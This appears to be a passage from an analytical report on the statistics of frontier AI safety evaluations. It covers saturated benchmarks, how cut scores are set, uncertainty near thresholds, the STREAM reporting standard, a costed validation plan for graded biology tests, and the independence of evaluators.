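GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the range, and the two Astra models always did. Scores therefore went straight from floor to ceiling and did not separate Sol from much weaker models or the two Astra models from each other. The Astra models' true success rates could still differ, since 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a rate as low as 78%, and 11 out of 11 with one as low as 76%. A pass/fail result for such a long task gives little warning that a model is close to succeeding. Recording how many stages a model completes would give more.

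### What developers rely on instead

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds it had set for easily ruling out dangerous autonomy in AI research. The company then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher with existing or near-future tools. Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed. Some of the 16 thought the model could already do this work with sufficiently powerful tooling. On one automated task, an experimental set-up had more than doubled the model's performance.

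Staff surveys are probably the least reliable of the alternatives. Employees know the work well, but they have a stake in the answer and can't see how productive they would have been without the model. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much Claude Mythos Preview had raised their productivity, the average answer was about fourfold. The company's estimate of the effect on overall progress was below twofold. Both could be right, since faster coding doesn't speed up everything else, but METR told Anthropic that it suspected the staff's answers were too high.

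Expert ratings are less prone to ceiling effects. Anthropic's uplift scale reserves its highest grade, 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and by September no expert had given any model that grade. The scale fits the higher weapons threshold well. But the panels are small, and the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 differed by as much as three points on a five-point scale. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Claude Mythos 5, although the automated tests showed modest gains. The experts mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were more pronounced, so the ratings could be too low for the released model.

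In another exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two teams included specialists and three didn't, and graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists using the model had largely closed the gap with specialists, but the exercise was too small to show this. Even if the two specialist teams had ranked first and second, that result would occur by chance one time in ten.

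Uplift trials like Anthropic's two in biology are better evidence because they measure what people achieve and include a control group. But they have been small and take too long to repeat for every release. Anthropic ran none for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more dangerous than Mythos 5.

That judgement illustrates how saturation can affect a decision. Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 higher. The example it describes in detail is a set of day-long protein-design projects. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, and an early version of Opus 5 failed to deliver in both of its runs. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. A handful of runs is a weak basis for overruling a whole set of tests, although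 Anthropic may well be right about the models, and its descriptions of how Opus 5 went wrong are more informative than the count.

### Where cut scores come from

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is one of the standard ways examination boards choose a pass mark. Experts imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate that candidate's chance of success on each item. The sum of each expert's estimates is that expert's proposed cut score. Suppose three biologists imagine a model that is barely good enough to get a beginner through a piece of laboratory work, and their estimates for ten tasks add up to 5.2, 6.0 and 7.1. The cut score is the average, 6.1, with a standard error of 0.55. Real panels are larger, and their members usually discuss and revise their estimates.

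Examiners have met many borderline students, but nobody has much experience with borderline dangerous models. The experts may also assume that a model that fails easy tasks will fail hard ones, which isn't always true of AI. With this method, a developer would still have to explain what its cut score means, and the spread between the experts' judgments would show how uncertain the score is.

The contrasting groups method uses real test-takers to set a cut score. Teachers judge which students are ready without looking at their scores, and the cut score goes where it best separates those students from the rest. For AI, this would require one group of models that independent evidence had shown to be dangerous and another that it hadn't. The laboratory trial of novices can't provide these groups, because its participants could choose among several models and few finished the work.

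Developers use people as reference points instead:

| Evaluation at Anthropic | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | Stated without a derivation |
| VCT | 0.221 | Average of experts |
| Sequence design and prediction | 75th percentile, then the best of 57 people | Results of skilled applicants and professionals |
| CoBench | 85% | Estimate of what a full substitute for staff would score |
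| Pace of AI progress | Twice the earlier rate | Company policy |

An expert average is easy to understand, but many of the experts would fall below it. Matching it also shows only that a model answers like a virologist, not that it could make a novice dangerous. The best score among 57 people is an even odder standard, because it tends to rise as more people take the test. Anthropic compares that score with a model's mean over eight attempts. One of Mythos 5.1's attempts at the prediction task beat the best person, so whether a model passes can depend on whether its mean or its maximum is used.

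Some thresholds have also changed. In July, a model reached "high concern" on one automated biology test if it succeeded by every method on at least one of ten targets. In September it had to succeed by every method on all ten, and Anthropic did not comment on the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. In February the research threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. By September it was the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or a dramatic acceleration of progress. There may be good reasons for these changes, but Anthropic should report results against both versions, as with the threshold for critical failures.

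The higher weapons threshold has no cut score. In the exercise Anthropic describes, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach the threshold, but asks what higher score would have triggered it. Without a number fixed in advance, a developer could find reasons to accept a 4, and later a 5.

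### Scores close to the line

Suppose a model scores 0.78 on a test with a threshold of 0.80, and the standard error is 0.04. The score is half a standard error below the line. If every true score was equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), the probability that the true score is above the line is

1 − Φ((0.80 − 0.78) / 0.04) = 1 − Φ(0.5) = 31%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer who reports only that the model "did not reach the threshold" leaves out a nearly one in three chance that it did.

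The prior can matter as much as the score. If the true scores of similar recent models averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the probability would rise from 31% to 49%. Uncertainty about the threshold matters too. If an Angoff panel had set the threshold with a standard error of 0.055, the probability would rise from 31% to 38%.

The acceptable probability that a model is dangerous depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to add unnecessary safeguards. If it is ten times as bad, the developer should add safeguards once the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With a standard error of 0.04, the probability reaches that level at a score of about 0.75. Setting the working threshold below the nominal one is a sensible way to handle error in capability tests.

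For Opus 5, Anthropic added some caution in a different way, by testing several versions from different points in training and reporting the highest score on each biology test. If three versions all had a true score of 0.78 and independent errors of 0.04, the highest of the three would average 0.81, and at least one would score above 0.80 in 67% of cases. The precaution is reasonable, but readers need to know the number of versions to interpret the result.

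A dispute in November 2026 centered on this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic's policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the speed-up at about twofold, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of it to AI. The middle of that interval is almost exactly 2 on a logarithmic scale, so the true figure is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

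*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it did not apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2, a decision that Mowshowitz disputes. An interval from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the speed-up has reached 2, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, which the policy should specify. Since the purpose is to catch a danger early, the burden should be on showing that the speed-up is below 2.

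The baseline is another difficulty. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy, as Cotra describes it, uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's ratio could be too low for the policy's purposes. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

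### Harder tests and linked scales

Adding harder items can remedy a ceiling effect, and they help most when their difficulty is close to the decision threshold. Forty items at difficulty 3 would measure a model at level 3 with a standard error of 0.21 instead of 1.0.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if evaluators added tasks four times as long as the current horizon, the best models would complete half of them after only about seven months. Finding people to spend a hundred hours on each task is also expensive. If evaluators estimate the human times instead of measuring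 them, they add error to the scale.

Scores on tasks that require judgement are still further from the ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. But people have to grade work like this, so evaluators who use such tasks to avoid ceiling effects have to deal with rater disagreement again.

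Finer rubrics are cheaper, because the evaluator can regrade old transcripts. They help only if the rubric is what causes the ceiling.

When a new test replaces an old one, the evaluator has to link the two scales or the old threshold loses its meaning. Suppose the tests share ten items and all items discriminate equally. The shared items have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale. The new scale is fitted to the new test alone, with zero set at the average ability of a stronger group of models, and the same items average −0.8 on it. Adding 2.0 to every level on the new scale converts it to the old one, so an old threshold of 3 becomes 1 on the new scale. If the shifts for individual items have a standard deviation of 0.6, the link has a standard error of 0.6/√10, or 0.19. If some of the shared items have leaked into training data, they will be too easy for newer models and the link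 will exaggerate those models' progress.

Sharing items doesn't work if the old models fail all of them or the new models pass all of them. AI evaluators have another option that school examiners rarely have, which is to give the new test to the old test-takers. Anthropic reports both versions of the VCT for two models after updating how it runs the test:

| Model | Old version | Updated version |
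|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

One score fell by 0.04 and the other rose by 0.03, so the models changed order and no constant adjustment can convert scores from one version to the other. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. That seems right with a threshold of 0.221, but with a threshold of 0.57, each model would have received opposite verdicts on the two versions. Linking the versions properly would require data from more than two models.

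Anthropic also puts many benchmarks on one scale with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and Opus 5 scores 160.7. A combined scale stays useful when individual benchmarks saturate, as long as new ones are added, but it measures general capability, so it can't replace a threshold for a particular danger. The interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Those samples overlap heavily, and for a simple average this method gives an interval about half as wide as it should be.

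Reporting the standard error at the threshold is the easiest of these remedies, and developers can do it with the tests they already have. They need the standard error near the cut score, because the average over the whole scale can be much smaller or larger. For Opus 5's score of 0.802, a standard error of 0.04 would mean a 52% chance that the true score was above 0.80. Even with a standard error of 0.01, the chance would be only 58%.

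## A validation procedure for a graded safety evaluation, with its costs and reporting rules

An evaluator can combine these methods into one plan. For example, a hypothetical evaluation has 40 open-ended tasks, each describing a harmless laboratory experiment that has gone wrong. Three experts and two model graders score the answers of 20 evaluated models. An answer gets 0 if it is useless, 1 if it only identifies the fault, 2 if it gives a fix that an experienced biologist could use, and 3 if a novice could follow the fix. A model that averages 2.0 or more gets extra safeguards.

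Some figures in the cost estimates come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting evaluations. In its invented examples, graders train for two hours and spend eight minutes on each answer, and experts who take a test earn $200 an hour.

| Stage | Data | Statistic | Revise if | Expert hours | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Content | Three experts rate every task and check its rubric | Share who find the task relevant | Any expert finds it irrelevant | 26 | 1 week |
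| 2. Pilot | Two rounds of 30 answers to spare tasks | Krippendorff's alpha | Alpha is below 0.67, or one rule causes most disputes | 42 | 2 weeks |
| 3. Agreement | 200 answers, each graded by all three experts | ICC(2,1) and each expert's severity | The ICC for the experts' average is below 0.80, or one expert's severity moves models across the cut score | 80 | 2 weeks |
| 4. Model graders | Both graders' scores for the same 200 answers | Agreement with experts, and average error for each developer's models | A grader does worse than the weakest expert or favours one developer | 12 | 1 week |
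| 5. Tasks | Scores of 20 models on 40 tasks | Correlation of each task with the rest | The correlation is negative and an expert finds a fault | 4 | 2 days |
| 6. Repeat runs | Three runs of every task | Standard error near the cut score | Two standard errors exceed 0.25 points | 0 | 2 days |
| 7. Baseline and cut score | 12 specialists take the test, and the three experts estimate a borderline score | Average and standard error | The standard error exceeds 0.15 points | 156 | 2 months |
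| 8. Outcome | 120 novices work with a high-scoring model, a low-scoring model or neither | Difference between groups | The high-scoring model helps no more than the low-scoring one | 180 | 4 months |

The full procedure takes 500 expert hours, which costs $100,000 at $200 an hour. The first six stages take 164 hours and about six weeks. The last two take two thirds of the hours, mostly because people have to sit the test and experts have to grade long pieces of work. The evaluator should write down the conditions for revision before collecting any data.

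### What each stage could find

With three experts, the usual 78% rule for relevance requires all three to rate a task relevant, but about five of the 40 tasks would pass if the experts decided by coin toss. Adding three reviewers for this stage alone would take about 20 hours and make the check much stricter.

Suppose alpha in the first pilot round is 0.55, and most of the disputes concern answers without a safety warning. One expert has been deducting a point for a missing warning, although the rubric has no rule about warnings. The evaluator adds one, and alpha rises to 0.74 on 30 new answers. Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of alpha, so the pilot is more useful for finding faults like this one than for proving that the raters agree.

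For the main study, the evaluator picks ten of each model's 40 answers at random, balanced so that every task appears five times. The experts grade these answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If the ICC for one expert is 0.68, the reliability of the three experts' average is 0.86, which is good enough to test the graders against.

Each expert's scores correlate at about 0.74 with the average of the other two. If grader A's scores correlate at 0.75 with the same averages and grader B's at 0.58, only grader A passes. The evaluator can rewrite grader B's prompt, but needs new expert grades to test the new prompt fairly. Holding back half of the 200 answers at the start would provide them.

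Four of the 20 models come from the company that made grader A, so the experts have graded 40 of that company's answers and 160 others. If the differences between the grader's and the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a self-preference of 0.3 points, but it would usually miss one of 0.1. This calculation treats the answers as independent, which is optimistic because the company's 40 answers come from only four related models.

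The task check is even weaker. With 20 models, a sound task whose true correlation with the other tasks is 0.3 will show a negative correlation about 10% of the time, so about four of 40 such tasks would look faulty by chance. An expert should therefore reread the eight tasks with the lowest correlations, and the evaluator should delete only those with a fault the expert can describe. Twenty models are also too few for a useful factor analysis.

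In the outcome study, novices write a plan for a harmless procedure. With 40 people in each group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. It could easily miss a smaller benefit, and the outcome is still only a written plan. But unlike the earlier trials, it compares models with different scores.

### The week before a release

Outside evaluators often get little time with a new model. SecureBio, for example, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. A week is too short to validate a new rubric, but a team can use that time to check that a rubric it has already validated still works on the new model.

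The team runs the 40 tasks three times, and grader A scores all 120 answers. The three experts grade a random 40 of them, which takes 16 hours, and spend another six discussing disputes. The total of 22 hours costs $4,400. The team then corrects the grader's average:

corrected average = grader's average on all answers + average of (expert score − grader score) on the shared answers

If the grader's average is 2.10 and the experts score the shared answers 0.20 lower than the grader does, the corrected average is 1.90. The grader alone would have put the model above the cut score of 2.0, and the correction puts it below. The standard error from grading only a third of the answers by hand is

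0.6/√40 × √(1 − 40/120) = 0.08

If the team had used only the 40 expert scores, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error would have been 0.10 instead of 0.08. The model grader therefore helps, but less than one might expect from 80 extra answers. The range within two standard errors of 1.90 is 1.74 to 2.06, which includes the cut score. The experts could grade the other 80 answers in 32 hours, within the week. That would remove this error but not the error from the choice of tasks, so the developer might reasonably add the safeguards anyway.

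### STREAM, criterion by criterion

STREAM, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for giving the minimum. These are the criteria most relevant to graders, rubrics, baselines and thresholds:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Whether a score could be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether they were set before the test |
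| Rubric | How it was developed and by whom | Any quality checks |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| Human grading | Content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha |
| Model grader | The base model | Any modifications |
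| Model grading | Summary of the rubric, instructions and method | An example prompt, and whether several scores were combined |
| Check on the model grader | Whether anyone validated it, and against whom | An agreement statistic, or a reason for not checking |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |
| People in the baseline | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
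| Baseline scores | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, and differences from the test given to the AI |
| Baseline conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and time actually spent |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Supporting details and main uncertainties |
| Possible refutation | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance |

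STREAM requires developers to report rater agreement, uncertainty and a description of the rubric, but not the rubric itself. Its rule on model graders is the weakest, because a developer who never checked one can earn full credit by briefly explaining why not.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer whose experts had an alpha of 0.20 would get full credit for publishing it. The disclosure would still be useful, since readers would know not to trust the scores. But STREAM would not require the developer to test whether high scores predict what novices can do.

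### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of them independently judged every criterion, then all three settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by vote. They also let the companies comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so raters with no stake in the standard might have scored the reports differently.

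| Report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 each |

Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were partly or fully satisfied by at least one report, so developers could improve by copying each other. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or concrete results that would have refuted its conclusions.

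These omissions can hide real differences. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, and all three reports predate STREAM, so the low totals reflect what developers chose to disclose rather than a failure to follow the standard.

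### International and American guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It is firmer than STREAM about model graders, which it says evaluators should validate against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should also report uncertainty and use the same rubric and graders for every model. The guide says only that they "may" consider agreement between raters, and it has no rule about publishing rubrics.

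It leaves out much of what this plan covers, including expert assessments, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Some of its advice suits larger tests better. It suggests using 70–80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the reported score, a split the International Network calls a rule of thumb. That would leave the invented evaluation with only 8 to 12 scored tasks. Writing spare tasks for the pilot achieves the same separation and keeps all 40 for the final score.

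The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Because the draft is voluntary, it does not require anyone to measure rater agreement, disclose a rubric or report uncertainty.

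A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, is more useful for the statistics. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can separate the effects of models and items. This method often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. It also estimates how hard each item is and how much of the variation comes from each source. An evaluator could therefore use a similar regression for the 200 expert-graded answers, where no model has expert grades on every task.

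Neither document covers trials like the outcome study. In November 2026 NIST published a draft on such trials, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February.

### Secrecy, expiry and cost

Full reporting isn't always practical, because some material on hazardous subjects has to stay private. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* accepts withholding safety-critical datasets, findings that could help attackers, and test questions that might leak into training data. Developers can still publish an alpha, a standard error or the number of graders without helping an attacker. The White House withheld much more when it finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. It disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing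 framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders can't judge the test.

For details that really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the model report. The statement should describe specific checks, because a sentence saying that experts reviewed the rubric is of little use. For example, a reviewer could recalculate alpha from the raw scores, regrade 40 answers in a little over five hours, and publish how many grades and how many rubric entries they disputed.

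Another objection is that a test may become outdated before anyone finishes validating it. Ho and Berg found that public biology benchmarks saturate quickly, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, performance would rise by about 40% during the four-month outcome study.

The best reply is to validate the parts of the evaluation that last longer than the tasks. The evaluator can keep the rubric, the trained experts and the 200 graded answers, and use those answers to test each new model grader. Replacing ten saturated tasks would then take about 25 expert hours: five to check that the new tasks are relevant and 20 to grade five models' answers to each. This works only until most new models earn the top grade of 3 on every task. The evaluator then needs a higher grade or harder tasks, and the experts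 have to practise again.

The 500 hours also depend on how long the answers are. If each answer were a full protocol that took 40 minutes to grade, the agreement study alone would take 400 hours instead of 80. For hazardous subjects, the shortage of biosecurity experts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Developers could share the burden by paying one outside institution to validate a common test.

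The International Network does not specify which steps an evaluator with few resources should do first. The content check and the pilot are the best candidates because together they take 68 hours and can reveal a bad rubric before the evaluator spends 80 more hours applying it. An evaluator who has the resources for only those stages should still use the test but describe a score near the cut score as inconclusive.

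### Who should grade

Murrie's forensic experts gave scores that favoured whichever side had hired them, so a developer's own staff shouldn't have the final say on a score that could delay its product. Outside graders may feel similar pressure if the developer chooses and pays them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), expert reviewers judged external reviews of AI companies to be "far from independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a range of external testers.

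Anthropic and OpenAI have since given independent evaluators internal access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

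These terms are an improvement on a week of access to a finished model, since someone inside the company can see how the company chose the test and what it left out. But redactions can remove important evidence, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A delay can be similarly harmful if the report appears after the release it was meant to inform. Future agreements could set a maximum delay and let the evaluator state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

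Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners have government authority, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. METR also says that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models for its research. An evaluator that depends on such access might hesitate to publish a harsh report, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that METR has done so. For every assessment, SecureBio follows written principles that expand on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such rules are most useful when they require evaluators to disclose who paid them, who gave them access and who could edit the report.

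Embedded evaluators are well suited to choosing the tasks, watching the runs and checking the analysis, but less suited to grading, because they know which model they are scoring and work alongside the people who built it. In the invented evaluation, an outside body would recruit the three experts and pay them from a fund that several developers contribute to. The experts would receive answers from all 20 models in random order, with names and identifying phrases removed, and would submit their scores before anyone at the developer saw them. The developer could dispute a grade only in writing, and the outside body would publish the original score next to any revised one.
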